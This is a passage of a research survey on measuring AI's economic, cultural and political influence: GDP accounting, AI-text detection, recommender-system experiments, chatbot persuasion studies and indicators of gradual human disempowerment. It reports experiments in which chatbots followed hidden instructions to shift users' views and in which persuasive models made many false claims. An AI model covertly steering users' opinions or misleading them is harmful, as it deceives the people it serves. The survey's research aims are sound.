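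In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treat AI production as a single sector. They estimate its size at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of US GDP. But they estimate that its quality-adjusted output grew by about 2,600% in a year because of more data centres, better chips and, above all, better algorithms.

With such growth, a sector's contribution depends heavily on which year's prices the calculation uses. Suppose AI rises from 0.5% to 0.8% of GDP by value while its quality-adjusted output multiplies by 27. At the first year's prices, this adds 13 points to GDP growth (0.5% × 26). At the second year's prices, when the same AI output costs far less, it adds less than 0.8 points. US statisticians average the two methods, but no average can measure how useful the extra output was, because users don't become 27 times as productive when a model costs 1/27 as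 much to run.

AI's share of income is also a poor measure of its effect, because it reflects how much competition the supplier faces. Suppose the permit office rents its AI at the officer's rate per minute. Each application takes 33 minutes, and the AI does the reading in 3 of them. The supplier therefore gets 9% of what the office spends, although the office needs the AI so much that losing it would cut output by 45%. If a rival halves the price, the supplier's share falls to 5%, but the office depends on the AI as much as before. A supplier with no rivals could charge up to the cost of the 30 minutes of reading that the AI replaces, and so take half of what the office spends.

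In this example, the officer still receives most of the money because nobody else can make the decisions. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which that bottleneck disappears because AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. As computing power grows, AI takes over every task that would otherwise hold back growth, though people may keep doing some less essential work. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

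For example, suppose 10 units of computing power could do everything human workers do. If the economy also has 90 units of computing power, total output is proportional to 100 and labour's share of income is 10%. If computing power grows from 90 units to 990, labour's share falls to 1%. Wages have not fallen, but nearly all the additional income has gone to whoever owns the computers. People could live well on almost no labour income if everyone owned an equal part of the computers, but if a few people owned them all, most of the population would have only the 1% to share.

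In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income also equals its counterfactual impact: if everyone stopped working, output would fall by 1%, which is what his title refers to. The two match because people and computers can each produce without the other, so there is no joint output to divide between them. Today's economy still needs both, and labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to how much the economy needs people. If the permit office's AI supplier lost its only competitor and raised its price, the officer's share of the office's spending would fall, but the office still couldn't decide applications without the officer.

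## AI's share of what people read, watch and hear

Much of what people read and watch is free, so prices are a poor measure of AI's part in it. Researchers have measured three other quantities: the share of content that AI produces, the share of people's attention that AI-produced content receives, and the share of people's exposure that a ranking system determines by choosing what each person sees first. These shares can differ widely. For example, AI could write most of the articles on a website that has almost no readers. On another site, people could write every article while an AI system decides which ones readers see.

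### How much text AI produces

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of publicly accessible web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an archive that takes regular snapshots of the web. That share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

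Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so a raw count of flagged pages is biased. If the true share of AI pages is π, then

share flagged = π × (share of AI pages caught) + (1 − π) × (share of human pages flagged by mistake).

For example, a detector might catch 60% of AI pages and wrongly flag 2% of human ones. If it flags 16% of all pages, the true share is (0.16 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or about 24%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, with error rates that vary by language, type of site and text length. They estimate the false alarm rate partly from pages archived before 2022, when AI text was rare.

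The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) got a much lower figure from the same archive, finding significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. The studies shared a detector, but Pew did not correct for AI pages it missed, and Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages and counted AI editing more broadly. These differences are likely reasons for the gap. Language can't explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was more common in English than in other languages.

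The share also depends on which pages are counted, since many are older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release, Bestvater and colleagues put AI's share at over a third, although Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimates that AI was the main author of 49.9% of new English-language articles in early 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

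### Estimates from word frequencies

Other methods estimate AI's share of a whole collection without classifying any single text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. They treat the sentences in the reviews as a mixture,

(1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is the distribution of human-written sentences, Q is the distribution of AI-written ones and α is the fraction written by AI. To estimate P, they count how often each adjective appears in older reviews that people are known to have written. To estimate Q, they give a language model the same papers and reviewing instructions and count the adjectives in its reviews. They then choose the α that makes the actual sentences x₁, x₂ and so on most probable, by maximising

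Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)].

If a single word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 3% of sentences in the new reviews, then α, the estimated AI share, is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. Using all the adjectives instead of one word, Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method outside science. It estimated AI's share of the text in late 2024 at up to 24% in corporate press releases, about 18% in consumers' complaints about financial companies and 14% in United Nations press releases. Growth had slowed sharply by the end of 2023. The method can't show whether this was because adoption had levelled off or because newer models' writing had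 become harder to distinguish from people's.

The results also depend on the reference texts. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) applied the method to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and estimated an average AI share of 4.4%. The figure was 17% in economics and management, and in the arts and humanities, because academics in those fields already used many of the words that are common in AI text. Using separate reference texts for each country and field left the average about the same but made the false readings much more even. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, used a version of the method and estimated an average AI share of 15% for human-written texts and 89% for AI-written texts.

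The excess vocabulary method is an alternative that needs no sample of AI writing. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues introduced it in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) and concluded that AI had processed at least 11% of that year's biomedical abstracts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak refined it in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), using 1.2 million papers. They select words that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release, fit a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022, and extend the line to predict how often people would have used the word without AI.

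Let p be the predicted share of papers containing a word, q the actual share, r the share among AI-assisted papers and β the fraction of papers with AI assistance. Then

q = (1 − β)p + βr, so β = (q − p) / (r − p).

The value of r is unknown but can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − p) / (1 − p). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33%, so AI must have helped with at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts. Counting papers that contain any of a large set of such words raises this minimum. If nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of the words, r is close to 1 and the minimum is a good estimate of β.

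By this method, 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. One polished paragraph is enough for a paper to count, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the text AI wrote. Among random 255-word passages, 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections showed signs of AI assistance. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) finds the same trend in Korean, estimating that the share rose from at least 7.8% of abstracts in 2024 to at least 33% in 2026.

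Word frequencies don't show who had the ideas. A researcher who writes a paper in Korean and has AI translate it may end up with the same telltale words as one who asks AI to invent the argument. If someone gets an argument from a chatbot and writes it up unaided, the AI's contribution won't show up in the word frequencies. Help with English probably explains much of the AI use in biomedical papers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI assisted 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from elsewhere.

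### How much attention AI content gets

Music streaming offers the clearest comparison of production with attention, because one company can count both uploads and streams. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that these tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still holds, AI tracks receive less than 0.5% of streams from real listeners.

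Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations, and in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) it credits its own measures for the low share of streams. According to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer took AI songs out of its playlists partly to see how many people would play them without prompting. The 1% to 3% therefore measures demand for AI music without recommendations, and doesn't show that listeners have rejected it. Listeners might not have noticed if Deezer had left the songs in, since 97% of people in a survey it commissioned could not tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test.

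The comparison also sets AI's share of new uploads against its share of streams from the entire catalogue, which includes decades of human-made music. Most new songs get few plays, whoever made them. It would be fairer to compare AI's share of uploads with its share of streams of songs uploaded in the past year.

Nobody has an equivalent count of reading across the whole web, but links provide a rough guide. Visokay and colleagues sort websites into six groups by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central, which include small businesses and personal sites. The two least central groups accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. If people spend more of their time on central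 sites, AI's share of what they read on the web is below 24%. But a page with few links may still attract many readers through search engines or social media.

### Separating the ranking system from the user

Social media and video platforms use machine learning to choose what each user sees. To measure how much this matters, researchers need to know what the same user would have seen otherwise.

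Twitter (now X) had a holdout for this purpose. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on a feed that simply showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with users who had the ranked feed. For any set of posts, they calculated

amplification = (share of ranked users who saw the posts / share of holdout users who saw them) − 1.

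In the spring and summer of 2020, ranking amplified posts by Conservative members of the UK parliament by 176% and posts by Labour members by 112%. An amplification of 176% means that 2.76 times as many people saw the posts as would have without ranking, so ranking accounted for 1.76/2.76, or 64%, of the Conservatives' reach among ranked users. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party.

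Yet when Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately, they found no significant association between amplification and party. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user only once. For example, two politicians might each reach 10% of users on either type of feed. If the chronological feed shows both to the same people and the ranked feed shows them to different people, their combined reach doubles from 10% to 20%, although each still reaches 10%.

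This design attributes everything users would see in a chronological feed to their own choices, since they chose whom to follow. But chronological order has its own bias, towards accounts that post often. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares the two kinds of feed for the same users and finds news outlets far more prominent in the chronological one. The design is also subject to interference, because people in the holdout see posts shared by people with ranked feeds, so ranking indirectly affects what they see. Huszár and colleagues therefore expect their figures to understate the full effect of ranking.

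*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) uses automated accounts instead of a holdout. It draws on the viewing histories of 125 real people, many of them heavy viewers of far-right videos, from a large panel of US desktop users. For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos the person had watched, which gave YouTube identical information about all four. One bot then watched the person's actual next 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

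The bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, on average, than those the real users had watched. The difference was small for people with centrist histories and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference to users' preferences and conclude that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating influence.

However, the bots show what the recommender does without the user, so they can't be used to estimate what the user would watch without recommendations. In the permit office, this would mean reporting the officer's impact of 10 decisions instead of the AI's impact of 20. Twitter's holdout does measure the ranking system's impact, so the two studies' results needn't add up to 100%. The real people also had recommendations on the screen while they watched YouTube. If a recommendation led someone to a far-right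 channel, the method would count that person's later visits to it as preference.

### How much a platform could change

A platform's influence over its users may be much greater than the influence it exercises today. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of what a platform could do, as empowerment does for an agent. Let z(u) be some outcome for user u, such as minutes spent watching a type of video, and let z_f(u) be what that outcome would be if the platform took action f, such as changing its ranking. For n users, performative power is

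P = max over f of (1/n) Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)].

It is the largest average change the platform could cause by any action available to it, counting the size of each person's change and ignoring its direction. If a new ranking made one person watch 20 minutes more, another 10 minutes less and a third the same amount as before, the average effect would be 3.3 minutes, but the average size of the change would be 10 minutes.

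Nobody can test every action a platform could take, but its influence is at least as large as the effect of any one of them. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes online search experiments by Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, who used a browser extension to rearrange results for real users. Consistently moving the top result down the page could divert as much as 66% of its traffic. The effect on a business also depends on how much of its traffic comes from search. A shop that gets 30% of its visits from search would lose about 20% of all its visits if its search traffic fell by 66%.

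The measure doesn't require a definition of what users "really" prefer, but it also doesn't divide the present outcome between them and the platform. It also describes only one firm at a time. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, competition between two perfectly interchangeable firms can reduce each one's performative power to zero, because users would leave if either tried to steer them. But if both firms ranked content the same way, ranking could still determine most of what people saw. Measuring each system separately would miss this combined effect, as it would with the permit office's replaceable AI products.

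AI assistants make production and ranking harder to separate, since the same system can select the sources and write the answer. Around half of US adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Most of the text they read from chatbots appears in private conversations, so surveys of the public web miss it. Search experiments count clicks, but someone satisfied with a chatbot's answer may not click on anything. Researchers could instead randomly vary which sources an assistant's answer draws on, then record what people later buy, read or do.

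### When recommendations change preferences

Over time, an algorithm changes its users' preferences, but any split between user and algorithm treats those preferences as independent of it. Suppose 10 of every 100 posts in someone's chronological feed are about politics. The person switches to a ranked feed, where 40 are, and starts following some of the accounts it suggests. When the person returns to the chronological feed, 30 are political, because it now includes posts from those accounts. Switching ranking off removed 10 of the 40 political posts, so the algorithm's share as measured in a short experiment would be 25%. If the person had never used the ranked feed, there would have been only 10, so the algorithm's share over the whole period is 75%.

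An experiment on X shows this pattern. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised the share who followed conservative accounts from 8.0% to 11.7% and shifted some of their political opinions. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, about 10% followed such accounts whether or not they switched to the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to.

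The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The first result comes from only 556 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 7.0 percentage points. The ranked feed was also the default, so people who started on the chronological feed may have differed from other users in how they would react to any change.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied this persistence in the recommender rather than the user. When bots with a far-right history began watching moderate videos, YouTube's sidebar recommendations became moderate within about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos remained on the homepage after 90. This shows how quickly the recommender adapts when a user's viewing changes, but because bots have no tastes, it can't show how quickly a person's tastes recover when the recommender changes.

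*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that experiments on individual feeds miss effects that depend on other users, because everyone else's feed stays the same. In the simulations of *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed made political debate less segregated, but the effect was visible only across the whole network. Hardt and colleagues note that creators may change the length, type or description of their videos to rank higher, so a recommender can influence what people make as well as what they watch.

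### AI wording in human speech

AI may also influence the language of people who never use it. Unscripted speech is a good test of this because AI rarely writes it. If the words that AI favours become more common in conversation while similar words do not, people are probably picking them up from AI text or from each other. Holzwarth and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yakura and colleagues as some evidence that people have begun to copy AI's style when they speak. Lectures and podcasts would be weaker evidence than casual conversation, because the speaker may be reading a script that AI drafted.

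Such copying would inflate the estimates based on excess vocabulary. If imitation alone had raised human use of "these" from 33% of abstracts to 40%, the minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts would be 0.10/0.60, or 17%, instead of 25%. Other writers avoid words that might make their work look AI-generated. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which tendency is stronger, but they expect both to be small compared with direct AI editing.

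Imitation of AI's style should count as part of the effect when measuring how far AI has changed the way people write, but it is an error when measuring how many authors used AI. Separating imitation from AI use will become harder, because the prediction of how people would have written without AI relies on a trend that ended in 2022.

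## AI's effect on political beliefs, votes and government decisions

What people read and hear changes an election result only if it changes how they vote or whether they vote at all. To estimate AI's part in a result, a researcher has to multiply several quantities:

votes switched = voters × share reached × effect on those reached × part of the effect left on election day × part left after the other side responds.

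Each vote switched from one candidate to another changes the lead by two. AI decided the result only if the total change it caused in the lead was larger than the winning margin. Most research has focused on how AI systems affect the people who talk to them.

### Persuasion in experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions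 would move opinions by 15.9 points.

The number of factual claims a model made explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. About 30% of the factual claims made by the most persuasive combinations were wrong, compared with 16% on average.

A study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in Nature the same month, measured changes in support for candidates rather than issues. According to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland found larger effects. A four-point shift does not necessarily change a vote. Someone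 whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump, while someone who moves from 48 to 52 may switch. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

The 3.9 points are about four times the average effect of political advertisements in tests from the 2016 and 2020 elections, but the effects of such advertisements are small. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on candidate choice in US general elections was zero. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or on views of the candidates.

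AI's impact also depends on who would otherwise have tried to persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and AI moved them by 12.9. AI's impact is therefore 12.9 points for a campaign that would otherwise have used nobody, and 4.6 points for one that would have used an elite debater. Much of AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at a human typing pace, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

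### Persistence and exposure in ordinary use

Much of the effect fades. In the Science experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the comparison with debaters, the effects of both AI and people decayed substantially within months. In the same project, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity, but the effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up.

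A bigger limitation is that people rarely have such conversations unless somebody pays them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 US registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, a randomly chosen group got a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical referendum, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1 point, which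 could be due to chance.

The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never came across it. This was despite the researchers' choice of a topic with many natural openings, and the economic news and suggested questions they added to create more. But rarity doesn't explain the whole difference. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it because of the instructions was about

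0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations,

or a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A few sentences about UBI in a chat about something else evidently persuade less than a whole conversation on the subject.

People in the treated group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that made its chatbot push harder might change more minds, but it would risk losing users or getting caught. The study tested one restrained instruction on one issue, and Velez and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to persuade could have a stronger effect.

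Campaigns can use AI to start conversations with voters by text. Wisconsin Public Radio describes an AI assistant that texted undecided voters in a state Supreme Court race on behalf of groups supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that by the 2026 midterms, a growing number of campaigns were using AI agents that can each hold thousands of conversations a day. Taylor won, but that doesn't show whether the texts changed any votes. Finding out would require a holdout group of undecided voters who receive no texts. The AI's reach may be limited, because a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over only if the voter replies, as a Republican strategist explains in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*.

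### An invented election

Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 2,000 votes out of 1,000,000, after A's campaign used an AI system to text with voters. Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so the table gives a low, middle and high value for each.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who have the conversation | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Rise in A's vote among them | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points |
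| Part of the effect left on election day | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Part left after B's campaign responds | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Votes switched to A | 10 | 600 | 36,000 |
| Change in A's lead | 20 | 1,200 | 72,000 |

On the middle estimate, A would still have won without AI, by 800 votes. But the high estimate is 3,600 times the low one, even though no single input varies by more than a factor of 25.

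The inputs are unlikely all to be at their lowest or all at their highest. If their errors are unrelated, and each input could be wrong by a factor f in either direction, the combined factor is roughly

exp(√Σ(ln f)²).

Here the factors are 5, 3, 2 and 2, which combine to 8.9, so the AI switched somewhere between about 70 and 5,300 votes. Deciding the election required switching more than 1,000, so the AI may or may not have decided it.

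A persuasion experiment that removed all doubt about the conversation's effect on people who have it would only narrow the range to between 90 and 3,900. Knowing exactly how many voters had the conversation would narrow it to between 140 and 2,600. With these inputs, a good count of who talks to AI about politics would reduce the uncertainty more than another measurement of how persuasive AI is.

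Even if AI decided the election by switching 3,000 votes, other causes may have been decisive too. A television debate and a newspaper endorsement might each have switched more than 1,000 votes, and if any one of the three had been missing, A would have lost. As with smoking and asbestos, the shares of the result attributed to each cause would add up to more than 100%. The 3,000 votes would be only 0.6% of A's total. If B's campaign had an equally persuasive AI system, the two might cancel out, leaving AI with no net effect on the result, but neither campaign could safely stop using AI.

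### Feed experiments

Ranking algorithms reach people far more often than persuasive chatbots do, because they choose posts every time someone opens an app. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The research team had predicted this would reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and led them to use the platforms less, but it did not detectably change their political attitudes.

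Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to limit false claims about voter fraud. The comparison was therefore partly with an emergency feed, not the usual one. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed. Using different data, Bagchi and colleagues found that such sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% around the time of the changes. If the emergency measures caused that whole fall, and it applied equally to the experiment, the usual ranked feed would have contained only

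1 − 0.591/0.76 = 22%

less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This is a rough correction, because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and cover slightly different periods. The criticism also doesn't show that the usual algorithm affects attitudes, only that the experiment was not a clean test of it.

Later experiments on X did find effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of US users in the summer of 2024. For a week, it moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. The study was completed by 1,256 people, including control groups whose feeds stayed the same. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party,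 on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to at least three years of the long-term trend in hostility between American parties. The final survey came right after the experiment, so the study can't show how long the change lasted. It also tested changes to X's ranking, so it doesn't measure the effect of the ranking X already uses.

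The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues tested the company's own algorithm. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, seven weeks on the ranked feed raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%. It also lowered the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The effects on opinion seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents.

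### Effects that outlast the algorithm

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these changes. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, 23.4% of those who kept it considered the investigations unacceptable, compared with 22.4% of those who moved to the chronological feed. Dividing the difference between the two feeds by the ranked-feed percentage gives an estimate of how much of this belief among ranked-feed users is due to the algorithm. The estimate is 22% (5.6/25.2) from switching the algorithm on and 4% (1/23.4) from switching it off, and the latter is indistinguishable from zero.

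The two groups may differ in other ways, but the accounts that people kept following are a good explanation for the gap. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Followed accounts keep posting and can continue to influence people, whereas the effect of a chatbot conversation fades after it ends.

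The Meta experiment can't rule out that the algorithm influenced participants before the experiment began. They had already been using ranked feeds, so removing the ranking may not have undone its past effects. To measure those effects, a platform could randomly assign new users to a ranked or chronological feed from the day they join.

Attribution is difficult even with that experiment. The algorithm suggested an account, the user decided to follow it, and a person wrote its posts. If any of the three had been missing, the user's opinion might not have changed. The whole effect would then be an interaction among the three, but an experiment that varies only the algorithm would measure all of it as the algorithm's effect.

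### Opinion changes that nobody chose

When a campaign's chatbot wins votes for the campaign's candidate, people are using AI to influence other people. That may concentrate power, but people still choose the direction of the change. AI has an influence of its own when it moves opinion in a direction that neither its owners nor its users chose.

General-purpose chatbots are a likely source of such influence. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who used AI to research their ballots and to decide whom to vote for. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. These requests make up a small share of use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found that 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude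 in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

A campaign that tells a chatbot to be persuasive may also get false claims it did not intend. In a commentary on the Nature study, quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when it is told to remain truthful.

Researchers can separate the owner's influence from other influences by reversing the chatbot's instructions. Suppose a chatbot moves voters 4 points towards candidate A when instructed to support A, and 2 points towards candidate B when instructed to support B. The part due to the instructions is (4 + 2)/2, or 3 points. The other part is (4 − 2)/2, or 1 point towards A whichever candidate the owner prefers. That point might reflect a bias in the model, better arguments for A, or a larger number of voters who were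 already close to supporting A.

The results of the UBI experiment are hard to interpret. Hidden persuasion moved opponents 0.057 standard deviations towards UBI and supporters 0.022 away from it, a slight advantage for UBI. Open conversations moved opponents 0.22 towards UBI and supporters 0.42 away from it, a larger advantage for the case against UBI. If these differences are real, a fixed bias in the model can't explain both.

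Researchers outside X can't reverse its algorithm's objectives in this way. The algorithm might promote conservative posts because X's owner chose that, or as a side effect of promoting whatever gets a reaction. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. The earlier holdout study of Twitter, conducted when the company had different owners, also found an advantage for right-wing parties in most countries, which makes a side effect more plausible but doesn't prove it.

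### AI in legislatures and agencies

AI can also change what a government does without changing any voter's mind. The Associated Press reported that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a ChatGPT-written ordinance on stolen water meters in 2023. A councillor had asked the chatbot for a proposal to stop the city charging residents for replacement meters, submitted the text unchanged, and revealed its origin only after it had become law. Because the councillor chose the policy, the AI had an influence of its own only if its draft contained provisions that the councillor hadn't asked for and the council would not otherwise have adopted. Similarly, the estimate that AI wrote 14% of the text in United Nations press releases doesn't show whether AI affected any UN decision.

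AI could also affect government decisions through letters to legislators and public comments. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent US state legislators more than 30,000 letters, some written by people and some by the language model GPT-3. Legislators were only slightly less likely to answer the AI's letters. Someone with a language model could therefore make a view look much more popular than it is. However, the experiment measured only replies, so it doesn't show whether the letters changed any legislator's vote.

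Officials may follow an algorithm's advice less over time. In 2011 Kentucky made a statistical risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail, but that the number of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits.

To measure how often an AI's advice changes decisions, an agency has to know how often its officials would have decided as the AI advised without seeing the advice. Suppose permit officers decide a random sample of applications before seeing the AI's recommendation, and their decisions match it 80% of the time. If they match it 95% of the time when they see it first, the advice changed at least 15% of those decisions.

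Some of those changes may be what the agency wanted. If 12 of every 15 changed decisions apply the agency's rules more consistently, the AI is carrying out a human policy in those cases. If the other 3 are refusals because the AI misreads an unusual address format, nobody at the agency chose those changes.

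## Tracking gradual disempowerment: proposals, data and feasibility

An agency can learn within months how often AI advice changes its decisions, but gradual disempowerment would unfold over years in many institutions at once. Tracking it would require measurements repeated in the same way every year. Kulveit and colleagues suggest what to measure in each of the three systems they discuss.

For the economy, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, it proposes measuring AI's share of widely consumed content and the number and depth of people's relationships with AI. For politics, it proposes tracking the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security services, how well democratic mechanisms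 still influence outcomes, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. It also proposes looking for early signs of feedback loops between the three systems, for example by tracking AI's part in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power.

### Indicators for a whole society

Several of these indicators are hard to define. Official statistics do not yet separate AI from the rest of GDP, and it is unclear which corporate decisions count as "major". Suppose a retailer's AI sets a million prices a year, while its board makes ten decisions about acquisitions and new stores. AI makes more than 99.99% of the company's decisions if every price counts, and none if only the board's decisions count. Counting only decisions that affect more than 1% of revenue would still exclude the prices, because each one affects too little revenue, even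 though together they determine nearly all of it.

Unsupervised spending is easier to count but also easy to hide. A company could reduce the figure to zero by having an employee approve every purchase, even if that employee approved 2,000 in an eight-hour day and spent about 14 seconds on each. The complexity of legislation is also an imperfect measure, because laws grew longer and more technical well before AI, and a chatbot may help people understand a law they could not have followed unaided.

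*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, gathers indicators of this kind. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a compound measure of how much power different groups have to shape the development and use of AI. A single number is convenient, but it can hide the change that matters most. For example, an index that averaged human influence over the economy, culture and politics would stay at 80 if the first two scores rose from 80 to 100 and politics fell from 80 to 40. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one system to spread to the others, so the fall in politics would be a warning for all three.

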